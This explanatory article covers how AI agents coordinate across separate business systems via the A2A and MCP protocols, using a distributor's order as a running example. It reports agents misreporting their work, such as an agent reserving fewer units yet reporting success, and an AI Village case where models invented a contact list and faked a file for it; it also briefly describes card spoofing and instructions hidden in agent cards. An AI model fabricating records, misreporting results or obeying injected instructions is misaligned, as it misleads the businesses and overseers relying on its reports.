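# AI agents that act together across separate business systems, and how their errors spread

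## Separate business systems and the agents that now connect them

A sizeable company keeps its records in several computer systems, with separate programs for sales, the warehouse and accounts, and often another for customer complaints. In the mid-2020s, companies began to put AI agents into these systems. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to read a request, decide on steps and carry them out in other software. Some agents now pass work to one another and change records in more than one system. They can take an order from a customer's email through to the delivery van without anyone retyping it, but they can also copy one agent's mistake from one system into the next.

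### Silos, and the older ways of joining them

A silo is a business system whose data and rules are separate from those of other systems. Silos are rarely planned. At a wholesale distributor, for example, the sales department might buy a customer database one year, and the warehouse might buy a stock program from a different vendor four years later. Each program has an owner who is responsible for its budget and contents and has little reason to change it to suit another department. The programs also define terms differently. In the sales database, an "order" is something a customer has agreed to buy, while in the warehouse program it is a list of goods to fetch from the shelves. Some separation is deliberate. Most employees have no access to the accounts system, because fraud is easier when one person can both enter a supplier and approve the payment.

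For any given fact, the company usually treats one system's entry as official, and that system is called the system of record. The stock database is the system of record for how many units are on the shelf, and the billing database is the system of record for what a customer owes. Other systems may hold copies, which can go out of date.

Before agents, companies connected their separate systems in roughly three ways. A programmer could write a fixed interface, which is code that copies the quantity field of a sales order into the matching field of the stock program, the same way every time until somebody changes the code. The sales system could also write out a file every night for the accounts system to load, which is cheap and reliable but leaves the accounts up to a day behind. Or a clerk could read one screen and type into another. Clerks are slow and make typing errors, but they may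 also question an order for 40,000 cases from a customer who normally buys 40.

Fixed interfaces take more work to build as the number of systems grows. Joining every pair among *n* systems takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, so four systems need 6 and ten need 45. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), companies that deployed agents early had the same problem, because agents from different software frameworks could not hand work to each other without custom code for each pairing. The foundation hosts open standards for agents, so it has a stake in that account. *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (Rijo, 2026) reports an estimate by Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising firm Adform, that custom integrations with the platforms that sell publishers' ad space take 250 to 350 days of work, against 50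 on a shared standard. This is one executive's estimate for one industry, but it is plausible that a shared standard reduces the work.

Agents can also create more silos. In Communications of the ACM's *Orchestration*, Chris McLaughlin, an executive at a company that sells software for coordinating agents, warns that firms are doing this by building agents in isolation, each tied to one department or use. In the Chinese trade press, CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026) draws a similar parallel with companies that once connected their reporting tools directly to each data source and ended up with tangled connections and many silos. *1 in 4 big US firms has no one in charge* (Rijo, 2026) reports some survey evidence of sprawl. The US firms surveyed by the agency Code and Theory averaged 183 AI tools, and only 15% of their AI investment worked as one system.

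### What changes when an agent makes the connection

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that works in a loop, planning how to make progress on a task, acting through the tools available to it, observing the outcome, and repeating. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In their account, the language model does the planning. Software around it, called the "harness", turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and further software gives it particular tools or a memory. A program that sends each incoming email to a language model once, for a summary, is not an agent because it has no loop.

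An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In a handoff, one agent passes a task and its context to another. A structured handoff puts this information in fixed fields that a program can check, instead of free text. An orchestrator is an agent or ordinary program that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents.

Suppose a customer emails the distributor to ask for 40 cases of a product. A fixed interface can't process the email because the request isn't entered in fields. An agent can read the email, look up the customer and the product, and fill in the right fields. If the customer has left out the delivery address, the agent can find the last one or write back to ask. It does much of what the clerk did, at closer to the speed of the interface.

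Agents are less predictable than fixed interfaces. A programmer who maps one field to another decides once what the fields mean, so a wrong mapping fails the same way every time and is at least easy to reproduce. An agent interprets the fields afresh on each run. Reid and colleagues list the ways language models are unreliable: they fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, respond differently to small changes of wording and misstate their confidence. When a field is missing, a fixed interface will often stop with an error message, whereas an agent may supply a plausible value that the next system cannot distinguish from a real one.

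### Three arrangements

Companies connect silos with agents in three quite different ways, and people often talk about them as one thing.

The simplest arrangement is a single agent with access to many systems. The distributor could give one agent a login to the sales, stock, billing and shipping databases and let it process the whole order. Rao Surapaneni of Google, speaking on a panel covered in The Information's *Building the Internet of Agents*, thought this worked well for a developer or department with full access to the data and tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, is enough for this setup. Such an agent may do a great deal of damage in all four databases at once, without another agent having to accept its output.

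Surapaneni placed the boundary where work passes from one silo to another. At that point, several agents, each with its own system, exchange messages, for which the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard. The agent that requests the work usually sees little of how the other does it. Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that the remote agent is opaque under this standard, so the requesting side receives what the remote agent returns but cannot see its reasoning, memory or tools. Agents can also hand off work instead of conversing. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems in which a router agent passes a query to a specialist agent in a single handoff, with the whole original context attached and often only one agent active at a time. They see little room for misunderstanding in this design. In coding tools, by contrast, an orchestrator starts several worker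 agents on parts of a job in parallel.

In the third arrangement, agents send each other no messages and affect each other only through shared records. For example, one agent changes a delivery date in a shared calendar on Monday, and on Tuesday another agent, working for a different employee, reads the date and books a lorry. Reid and colleagues found agents interacting this way through documents, calendars and code. These connections are easy to miss because nobody designed them, so nobody drew them on a diagram.

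Their definition of a multi-agent system covers the lorry case. It requires more than one agent, and the agents must be able to affect what each other does or knows, through any channel. This includes two scheduling assistants that can affect each other without ever having exchanged a message, but excludes the single agent with four logins, however many systems it touches.

### Three levels of common governance

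The same report sorts deployments by the minimum common governance between any two agents that interact, meaning the rules that each side can count on the other having to follow.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, sets their objectives and permissions, controls the systems they run on, and can change or stop any of them. It trusts the agents because it deployed them and knows where each one came from. The distributor's own agents are governed this way.

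In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, which they may negotiate among themselves or accept from a go-between such as a marketplace. If an outside haulage firm ran the shipping agent under such rules, the distributor could hold the firm to them but could no longer inspect the agent or switch it off. Trust between the two firms would then depend on the shared rules, and their goals may differ.

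In open environments, no central authority binds the parties. The distributor's sales agent might receive an order from an unfamiliar purchasing agent that nobody vouches for. Reid and colleagues make distrust the default here, with every interaction contained and verified, though participants can voluntarily adopt common standards and build public infrastructure to support them.

Risks accumulate with each level, while the organisation can control less. The report argues that a company enters a level through its deployment decisions, regardless of its technical skill. This is broadly right, but such a decision can be easy to miss. Reid and colleagues also note that consumers' personal agents are starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer-facing services, so a firm that thinks the agent on its public order inbox is dealing with people may already be dealing with other agents.

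### One order, carried out correctly

Most of what follows uses the example of a distributor with four agents, one each for sales, stock, billing and shipping. Each agent has its own database. All four have the same principal, the distributor, and work by exchanging messages under a single authority.

A customer emails an order for 40 cases. A case holds 12 units and the price is $20 a unit. The sales agent reads the email, finds the customer and the product in its database, and calculates that the order is for 40 × 12 = 480 units and comes to 480 × $20 = $9,600. It records the order and sends the stock agent a structured handoff with the product, quantity and unit of measure in separate fields. The stock agent checks that 480 units are free, reserves them and confirms. The sales agent, acting as orchestrator, then passes the order to the billing agent, which issues an invoice for $9,600,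 and to the shipping agent, which books transport for 40 cases and returns a delivery date. The sales agent sends that date to the customer.

| Database | Entry after the order | What it counts in |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40 cases of 12 units, at $20 a unit | Cases, units and dollars |
| Stock | 480 units reserved | Units |
| Billing | Invoice for $9,600 | Dollars |
| Shipping | 40 cases booked | Cases |

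The four entries describe one order, and no two of them look alike.

### How common this is

Companies have plenty of agents, but connected ones are much harder to find. For their report, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. As of mid-2026, they found deliberate coordination between agents rare and had not yet seen an organisation intentionally connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols, the way the distributor does. Their evidence comes from conversations, for which the report thanks ten people, so it can't provide a percentage. But it does concern whether companies connect their agents, which most of the larger numbers don't measure.

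*The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, by the research firm Forrester, similarly reports that three-quarters of the enterprise leaders surveyed said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority had them in meaningful production beyond glorified chatbots. Multi-agent systems at scale were "rarer still".

Surveys by companies that sell agents are more optimistic. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025) covers more than 500 technical leaders, of whom 57% said their organisations used agents for multi-stage workflows and 16% for cross-functional processes across teams. The fuller version, Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, describes the smaller group more broadly, as "cross-functional or end-to-end processes", which would include a single agent with many logins. The 16% therefore shows that agents work across departments, but not whether any of them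 work together. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* gives an average of 12 agents per organisation, but this figure doesn't show whether those agents are connected.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that more than 150 organisations were "supporting" the A2A standard in April 2026, up from more than 50 a year earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation still gave the figure as "over 150" when it took over the project in August. The foundation's membership had meanwhile grown from fewer than 40 to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), but those members back a family of projects, not just A2A. A firm can support a standard by building it into a product or endorsing it, without running any agents on it.

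Real uses exist. The Agentic AI Foundation says Huawei has made A2A the protocol between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is connecting to such assistants so that users can start messages and calls through them. The foundation also lists supply chain and financial services, but names no company in either. Phone assistants and apps do show independently built agents exchanging tasks, but these tasks are very different from a sales agent reserving stock.

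Rijo's explainer on A2A, published on the advertising trade site PPC Land, reports that 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol, as distinct from backing it. The figure appears in a picture caption that doesn't name the firms or define "use". Even taken at face value, it covers only AI firms, and most companies with siloed systems are not AI firms. In advertising, Schlosser concluded in September that neither of the industry's two agent protocols was running at scale.

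The newest numbers come from crawling the public web for agent cards, files that describe what an agent can do and how to reach it, published by the agent's owner. *Measuring the Agentic Web, Part 1* (Davis, 2026) surveyed the million most popular web domains on 20 November and found that 1,340 of 999,976, about one in 750, published something that lets agents find and use what the site offers. Only 558 of them used a format made solely for agents, such as an A2A card. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million domains and collected 310 valid A2A cards. The two surveys covered different sets of domains and used different criteria for what was valid, so the difference between their counts doesn't show growth or decline.

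Directories of companies that offer programming interfaces list more cards because these companies are more likely to have them. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 such companies with a card, and 258 of those cards conform to the specification. Lane (2026) mentions a tally of 934 conformant cards in *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish*. But a card is weak evidence of a working agent. Lane (2026) reports in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* that most of the companies examined had a card that listed one generic skill and was served by their documentation host.

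Crawls can also undercount agents. The distributor has no reason to advertise its stock agent to the public. The agent's card, if it has one, sits on the company's internal network, so a thousand firms could run the same arrangement without adding to any of these totals.

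## How agents find each other, exchange tasks and reach tools

The distributor's sales agent can use A2A, an open standard, to ask the stock agent to reserve 480 units, and the stock agent can use MCP, another open standard, to reach its database. The versions described here are A2A 1.0, which its maintainers froze in March 2026, and the MCP specification of 28 July 2026.

### Finding the stock agent

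In A2A, the client is the agent that requests a task, and the remote agent carries it out. The client starts by fetching the remote agent's card, the same kind of file that the web crawls counted. According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers (Ghumare, 2026), an agent normally publishes its card at a fixed path on its domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The client can also get the card from a registry or from its own settings. With four agents inside one company, a programmer would probably type in the addresses.

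A shortened card for the stock agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Stock agent",
  "description": "Checks and reserves goods in the warehouse.",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "(address on the company network)",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
  "skills": [
    { "id": "reserve-stock",
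      "name": "Reserve stock",
      "description": "Reserves a quantity of one product, counted in units.",
      "tags": ["stock"],
      "examples": ["Reserve 480 units of product P-118"] }
  ],
  "signatures": [ { "protected": "...", "signature": "..." } ]
}
```

The interfaces are the addresses where the agent takes requests and the formats it accepts. They appear in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it supports. A full card also lists the ways a client can log in. A language model choosing where to send work relies most on the skills, so their wording affects which tasks the agent receives. In this card, the rule that the agent counts in units appears only in a description, and no program enforces it.

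Version 1.0 also sets out how to sign a card. The owner puts the contents into a standard order and spacing, so that the same card always produces the same bytes, and signs those bytes with a private key. The client puts the card it fetched into the same standard form and checks the signature with the owner's public key. If someone has changed the address in the card since it was signed, the check fails. As Ghumare explains in the second part of the guide, a valid signature shows that the card is intact, but the client must still decide whether to trust whoever holds the key. The Agentic AI Foundation therefore overstates what signed cards do when it describes them as a means of verifying identity.

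Ghumare also reports two attacks described by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In the other, the attacker hides instructions in a card's descriptions and examples, which the client feeds to its own language model. A signature check can catch the copied card if the client knows which key to expect, but it does not protect against hidden instructions that the key's owner wrote.

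### Sending the task

The sales agent logs in by one of the methods on the card and calls an operation named `SendMessage`. Its message might be:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "messageId": "msg-501",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Please reserve stock for order 7731." },
      { "data": { "product": "P-118", "quantity": 480, "unit": "unit" } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The role "user" marks the message as coming from the client, which here is a program. Parts can hold text, files or structured data. The second part hands off structured data, so a program can check that the quantity is a number. A2A would also allow the whole request to be sent as one sentence of text.

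The stock agent can reply to a simple question with a single message. For a reservation it would more likely create a task, which has its own identifier and a state. A separate context identifier groups the tasks and messages of one conversation, so the reservation and a later question about it can share one. The names of the states all begin with `TASK_STATE_`, omitted here:

| State | What it means for the reservation | What the sales agent can do |
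|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | The stock agent has the request | Wait or cancel |
| WORKING | The stock agent is checking and reserving | Wait or cancel |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | A detail is missing, such as the unit | Supply it |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | The work needs a credential or an approval | Obtain it, refuse, or pass the request up |
| COMPLETED | The stock agent reports success | Open a new task |
| FAILED | The stock agent reports that it could not finish | Open a new task |
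| CANCELED | The work stopped before the end | Open a new task |
| REJECTED | The stock agent declined the work | Open a new task |

A ninth value, UNSPECIFIED, is a placeholder. The last four states in the table are final. Sending a message to a task in one of these states, or trying to cancel it, produces an error.

The stock agent returns its output as an artifact, A2A's term for whatever a task produces. Here it might contain a reservation number, the product and the quantity. By default, the sales agent's call stays open until the task finishes or pauses, which suits a check that takes a few seconds but not a job that takes twenty minutes. For longer work, the sales agent can ask for an immediate reply and then check the task periodically. It can also keep a connection open to receive a stream of updates, or register an address where the stock agent can send notices. The stock agent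 must try to deliver each notice at least once, and it may deliver the same one twice. If the sales agent requested an invoice every time it received a completion notice, without checking the task number, it could bill the customer twice for the same order.

Suppose the warehouse manager has to approve any reservation above 400 units. The stock agent moves the task to AUTH_REQUIRED and attaches an explanation. The sales agent can obtain the approval or, if it is working on a task for yet another agent, pause that task too and pass the request up. Ghumare notes that credentials should travel by a separate channel, because every agent in the chain could read a credential passed along it. Pausing the task doesn't authorize anything, and a credential given during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that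 the specification explicitly leaves open what the permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY has a reason to stress this gap, because it offers an identity system meant to fill it.

### Reaching the database

After accepting the task, the stock agent still has to change a record in the stock database. The distributor runs a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers operations on that database as tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, describes the exchange. The stock agent's software sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name and description, with a schema that defines the tool's arguments in machine-readable form. The language model picks a tool, such as `reserve_stock`. The software then sends a `tools/call` request with the product P-118 and the quantity 480. The server makes the change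 and returns a result as text, structured data or both.

A tool can also have a schema for its output. The server must then return data that fits the schema, and the client should check that it does. This checks the data's form, not its meaning. If the schema requires an integer, 480 passes whether it counts units or cases.

MCP separates requests that the server can't process, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, from failures inside a tool. A tool failure comes back as an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, for example that only 300 units are free. The specification recommends showing the explanation to the language model so that it can adjust the call and try again. This is useful when a date is in the wrong format, but in the reservation example, an agent might reserve 300 units and then report success. The sales agent would notice only if the artifact included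 the quantity and something compared it with the order.

If a tool needs more information, the server can return a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The stock agent can in turn set its own A2A task to INPUT_REQUIRED. A question from the database can therefore reach the sales agent and then the customer.

The July 2026 version of MCP has no sessions, so each request carries everything the server needs to interpret it. When a later call depends on an earlier one, the server issues a handle, such as a reservation number, and the language model has to pass it back. The release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that this worked better than state hidden in the connection, because the model can see the handle. However, it also gives the model one more value to pass correctly. The specification tells servers to check on every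 call that the caller has a right to the handle, but this won't catch an agent that confuses two of its own reservations.

### What the caller cannot see

The sales agent sees none of this second exchange, because the stock agent is opaque to it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists cooperation between opaque agents among the protocol's goals. This opacity lets a supplier offer an agent without exposing its data or methods, and replace the model or database behind it without breaking any client.

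The sales agent can't check how the stock agent reached its answer. When a task arrives as COMPLETED with 480 units reserved, the sales agent can't tell whether the stock agent changed the right record, called the database at all, or passed the job to a third agent. The stock agent sets the COMPLETED state itself, so the state is a report of success, not independent confirmation. The distributor can check more than its sales agent can, because it owns both agents and can read the stock agent's logs.

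Neither protocol defines a shared meaning for the data. A2A describes skills with names, tags, descriptions and examples, and Ghumare observes that a language model or a hand-written routing table must still match each task to an agent. The two companies or departments must agree separately on what "quantity" counts. The protocols also don't check whether the data is true, so a correct field can contain a false stock level.

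A2A also has no standard operation for undoing a completed task. Its cancel operation lets a client ask an agent to stop unfinished work, but the distributor would have to provide a separate skill for releasing the 480 units after the task has completed.

A card tells a client how to log in, but the agent's owner decides which clients to admit and what each may request. Companies often enforce these rules at a gateway, a program that all requests pass through. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, from a company that sells gateways, recommends rejecting outright a request that is addressed to billing but carries a credential only for support and names another customer in its message. A2A has no standard registry, so a large company has to build or buy its own directory of agents.

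### Eon's experience in production

Eon, a cloud data company, ran into several of these gaps. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes the company's assistant, Buzz, which answers questions using a customer's cloud inventory, sales records, support desk and call transcripts. A router agent picks a specialist for each question. About twenty specialists run in the same service as the router, which reaches them by ordinary function calls. Eon used A2A only for specialists that had to run elsewhere. One, for triage, held production credentials that Buzz should not have. Another, the "Eon agent", owned the definitions and tables behind the data, which changed on a different schedule from the assistant. A third was an agent that a customer might build and plug in, whose code Eon would never see.

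Schifter writes that custom interfaces would have worked for the first two agents. The customer's agent needed an interface contract that neither side had written specifically for the other, and the agent card provided it. An administrator enters an address and credentials, Buzz imports the skills from the card, and the next question can go to the new agent.

A2A had no dedicated place for the identity of the person making a request. The remote agent needed it because "active customer" could mean different things for different teams and regions, and without it the agent would answer as a general service account. Eon put the user's identity in the context identifier, and the remote agent extracted it. This workaround requires control of both agents. A2A version 1.0 advises clients not to create their own context identifiers unless they know how the remote agent will process them.

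Schifter calls missing provenance the biggest gap. An answer such as "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" reached the router as text, without the tables used, their age or the definition of success, and the router presented the number as fact. Eon wrote an extension that sends the executed query, the definitions, the age of each source and any caveats with the answer. Users can open these details, and the router adds a warning based on the stalest source. If the extra data is malformed or too new for Buzz to read, Buzz drops it without an error and still shows the answer, which keeps the service running but leaves that answer unsupported.

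Three more problems appeared in production.

- **Timeouts.** A client could default to a single call held open for the whole job, and the gateway in front of the triage agent gave up after sixty seconds. Long requests worked when an engineer ran them locally and failed through the gateway on every retry. Streaming fixed this, because regular updates kept the connection active.
- **Invisible failures.** Errors often arrived as events with no content, which the software dropped when it assembled the router's context. The router received nothing, noticed nothing and answered from whatever it already had. Eon now turns every error into text. Its first attempt overshot, and the router kept citing one old error in later answers until Eon told it to try the agent again.
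- **Full memory.** The remote agent accumulated the history of a conversation until it exceeded the amount of text its model could process. Conversations worked for twenty minutes and then began to fail. Eon's workaround changes the context identifier, which starts a fresh conversation for the same user.

The invisible failures are the most worrying for a company like the distributor, whose agents change records. If the stock agent's error were hidden in the same way, the sales agent could confirm an order for goods that nobody had reserved.

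Turning a working connection into a production one took about four hundred extra lines of code. Schifter would choose A2A again but admits that it "added failure modes rather than removing them". Because the foundation that hosts A2A published the account, the faults Schifter reports are more persuasive than Schifter's willingness to choose it again. The account covers one company's experience and gives no failure rates.

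### A short history, and the trouble with mixed versions

Eon was still using A2A 0.3 in August 2026, five months after version 1.0 appeared. Both standards are young and have changed quickly.

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025. That June it gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation and announced the project with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*). IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. A2A version 1.0 was released on 12 March 2026, and on 17 August A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. By November, according to Rijo, the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

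Version 1.0 broke compatibility with 0.3. Upgrading is easy when one team controls everything, but *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, points out that different teams often maintain connected agents and release them on different schedules. The programming kits also lagged behind the standard. The JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 on 22 July, four months after the freeze, and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) show that its integration product switched to 1.0 on 3 August, as a breaking change.

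Some version mismatches produce a clear error. Each client is supposed to state its version with every request, and the remote agent treats a request without one as version 0.3, even if the client is newer. If the agent supports only 1.0, it returns a `VersionNotSupportedError`. The agent's owner can fix this by offering a 0.3 interface on its card alongside the 1.0 one.

Some failures caused by the move from version 0.3 to 1.0 are harder to notice. Version 1.0 renamed the `completed` state to `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`, so a client that looks only for the old name could keep checking a finished task indefinitely. Version 0.3 also let agents mix a quick message with task updates in one stream, which 1.0 forbids. Code that does this still loads normally and fails only when a request reaches it.

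An agent can be impossible to find if its card is at the wrong path. The path for cards changed in July 2025, and *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* found 36 providers still using the old one, which a 1.0 client doesn't check. The catalogue is described as grading cards against 1.0.0, but it counts `supportedInterfaces`, the field 1.0 uses, as a fault, so its count of conformant cards is approximate at best.

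MCP's July 2026 version also broke compatibility with earlier versions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that the update removed sessions and the opening handshake in which client and server agreed on a version. The release announcement warned that migration would take work, especially for developers who had relied on session identifiers. A company's sales and stock agents may therefore use compatible versions of A2A while the stock agent and its database use incompatible versions of MCP. These failures are inferred from the published rules and migration guides, none of which reports how often they occur.

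### When a remote agent is worth having

The distributor could do without A2A. A fixed interface between sales and stock would be more predictable, and a programmer could test it thoroughly. A2A would save some of the work of building logins, task tracking and streaming for each new pair of systems, but the two sides would still have to agree on product codes and units, which is often the hard part. A2A becomes more useful when requests vary or new agents join often, as with Eon's customers.

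The other alternative is a single agent that holds all the tools. It would query the stock database itself through MCP, see the actual record and query again if something looked odd. Schifter distinguishes the two standards by who decides what an answer means. An MCP server returns rows and leaves the caller to interpret them, whereas the Eon agent chooses which tables to combine and how to define the measure. A remote agent is therefore useful when it knows the data better than the caller does, but it is a liability when the caller needs to check the answer.

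A single agent also has limits, because it needs credentials for every system and its model has to choose among a growing number of tools. *Production is the New Prototype*, 8th Light's notes from a 2026 developers' conference, describes how the software company Monday.com tried to divide the work. Its second version had more than twenty tools for each product area and a separate agent for each division. That version failed because the models became confused and costs rose sharply. The version now in production reveals tools to the agent progressively. Sceptics of multi-agent designs can fairly cite this case, but the second version added both tools and agents, so it's unclear which caused the failure.

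Eon's twenty local specialists are better evidence for the sceptics, because Eon favours A2A but found that a function call was enough where one team owned both ends of the exchange. MCP can also now do some work that once seemed to need a remote agent. It can pause a call to ask for information, and an official extension handles long-running tasks that the client checks periodically.

The sceptics are probably right about the distributor's routine order. Reserving 480 units takes a product code, a number and a unit, and a well-designed tool could do it without a second language model to interpret the request. A separate stock agent makes more sense if it must decide which customer gets scarce goods, or if the sales agent shouldn't have the warehouse's credentials. The case for a separate agent is strongest for shipping if an outside haulage firm takes that over, because the distributor couldn't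 import the firm's agent or expect a login to the firm's database.

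## How agents share context between databases that define things differently

A2A and MCP can carry a quantity from one agent to another, but neither defines what the quantity counts. Suppose the sales agent leaves out the structured part of its message and sends only a sentence: "Please reserve 40 of P-118 for order 7731." The customer wanted 40 cases of 12, but the stock database counts units, so the stock agent reserves 40 units instead of 480. The billing agent gets the same bare number from the sales agent, multiplies it by the unit price of $20, and issues an invoice for $800 instead of $9,600. The shipping agent happens to count in cases, so it correctly books transport for 40 cases.

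All three tasks return the status COMPLETED. The error may go unnoticed until a warehouse worker loads three full cases and four loose units into a lorry with room for 40 cases.

### Five ways to pass context

An agent's context is the information its language model receives before deciding what to do. One agent can pass context to another in five ways.

| Method | What can get lost | What it costs | What a program can check |
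|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Nothing, though the receiver may overlook a detail | The receiver processes everything, relevant or not | Whether the history is complete |
| Summary | Conditions, exceptions and units | A model call to write it | Its length and little else |
| Fixed fields | Anything that has no field | People must agree on the fields and maintain them | Missing fields, permitted values, arithmetic |
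| Reference to a record | The earlier state of a record that has since changed | A lookup, and permission to read the record | Whether the record exists, and its version |
| Shared store | The origin of an entry, unless the store keeps it | Upkeep, and access rules for every agent | The author, time and version of an entry |

When the agents share a reference, the sales agent sends only "order 7731", and the stock agent opens that order in the sales database, where the entry reads "40 cases of 12 units". A reference would have prevented the error, but the stock agent needs permission to read sales records. Unless the reference includes a version number, the stock and billing agents will also work from different versions if the customer changes the order to 50 cases after the stock agent opens it and before the billing agent does.

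A shared store, such as a common folder, shows every agent the same entries and can keep them as memory for later tasks. If an entry is wrong, every agent sees the same error. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it held the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A label showing who created the file, and from what source, would have given them a reason to doubt it.

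Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested the other methods by having GPT-5.4 take over 739 synthetic tasks that another model had started. A task counted as complete only if it met every requirement. GPT-5.4 completed 57.9% with the full history, 52.1% with a record organised into facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work, and 42.8% with a prose summary. The length limit cut off 284 of the summaries, which explains part of the gap. On 429 tasks without that problem, GPT-5.4 still met about three percentage points more of the requirements with the organised record than with the summary.

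GPT-5.4 completed 58% of the tasks when it received the full history, and 85.3% when the researchers gave it the correct state of the task directly. Supplying the state gave away some of what the model had to report, but the result suggests that working out the current state from a long record was a large part of the difficulty. The best format also depended on which model received it. Kimi K2 met fewer requirements on average with the organised record than with the latest part of the transcript.

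Summaries lose some kinds of information more than others. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen3-32B shorten conversations to 25 words. On a scale where 1 means everything survived, the facts needed for the task scored at least 0.97 with each model, while the limits on how agents could use those facts scored between 0.56 and 0.69. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes how shortening a handoff can turn an instruction to stop into a caveat. At the distributor, "Do not ship until the credit check clears" might become "credit check pending". *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) calls it "scope distortion" when a delegation omits, changes or broadens an inherited limit.

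Fixed fields, by contrast, can lose information. A customer may want the goods only if all 40 cases can arrive together, and a form with no field for that condition leaves it out. A notes field would preserve the condition, but a program couldn't check it.

### Where databases disagree

The missing unit is one of several mismatches between databases. The sales database might list a customer as C-2041 while the billing database lists the same customer as 88310. An agent that matches records by name instead could invoice "Harbour Foods" for goods that went to "Harbour Foods Catering".

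Databases that use different time zones can record the same transaction in different months. A $9,600 order that arrives in Chicago at 7 p.m. on 30 November has a timestamp of 1 a.m. on 1 December in Coordinated Universal Time, which many databases use. If the billing database uses that time and the sales database uses Chicago time, sales would count the order in November and billing would count it in December.

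Definitions are harder to reconcile because both sides may be right. Sales might call a customer active if it has ordered in the past year, while billing counts any customer with an open account. Eon had this problem with the same term. Copies of the same data can also disagree if they were made at different times. If the sales agent reads last night's copy of the stock table, it may promise 480 units that went to another order this morning.

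Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, studied six companies that were building agents to query their data, then reproduced the companies' problems in a test of 104 questions. One dataset lists a book as `bid_123` in one database and `bref_123` in another. A second dataset gives contract amounts in different formats, such as 1500000, $1,500,000, 1.5M or words. The researchers tested three agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best answered 57% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Bad plans or faulty code caused 90% of the wrong answers, rather than choosing the wrong data. The researchers damaged the data on purpose, so the test doesn't show how often agents make mistakes on ordinary company databases, and newer models would probably do better.

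### Fields and checks that stop the error

A structured handoff, such as a form, gives the receiving agent a reason to stop when information is missing. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request as text, and the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot sends a form instead, the fields for airport and cabin class are empty, and the booking agent asks about them.

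For the distributor's order, the fields might be:

```json
{
  "order": "7731",
  "order_version": 1,
  "product": "P-118",
  "ordered_quantity": 40,
  "ordered_unit": "case",
  "units_per_case": 12,
  "reserve_quantity": 480,
  "reserve_unit": "unit",
  "unit_price_usd": 20,
  "total_usd": 9600
}
```

Before the stock agent acts, a program can refuse the handoff if `ordered_unit` is empty, which would have stopped the bare "40", or if it is anything other than "case" or "unit". The program can also confirm that 40 × 12 = 480 and that 480 × $20 = $9,600. Billing can compare its own total with the one in the handoff, which would stop an $800 invoice. When the stock agent replies, the program can compare the quantity it reserved with the quantity in the order.

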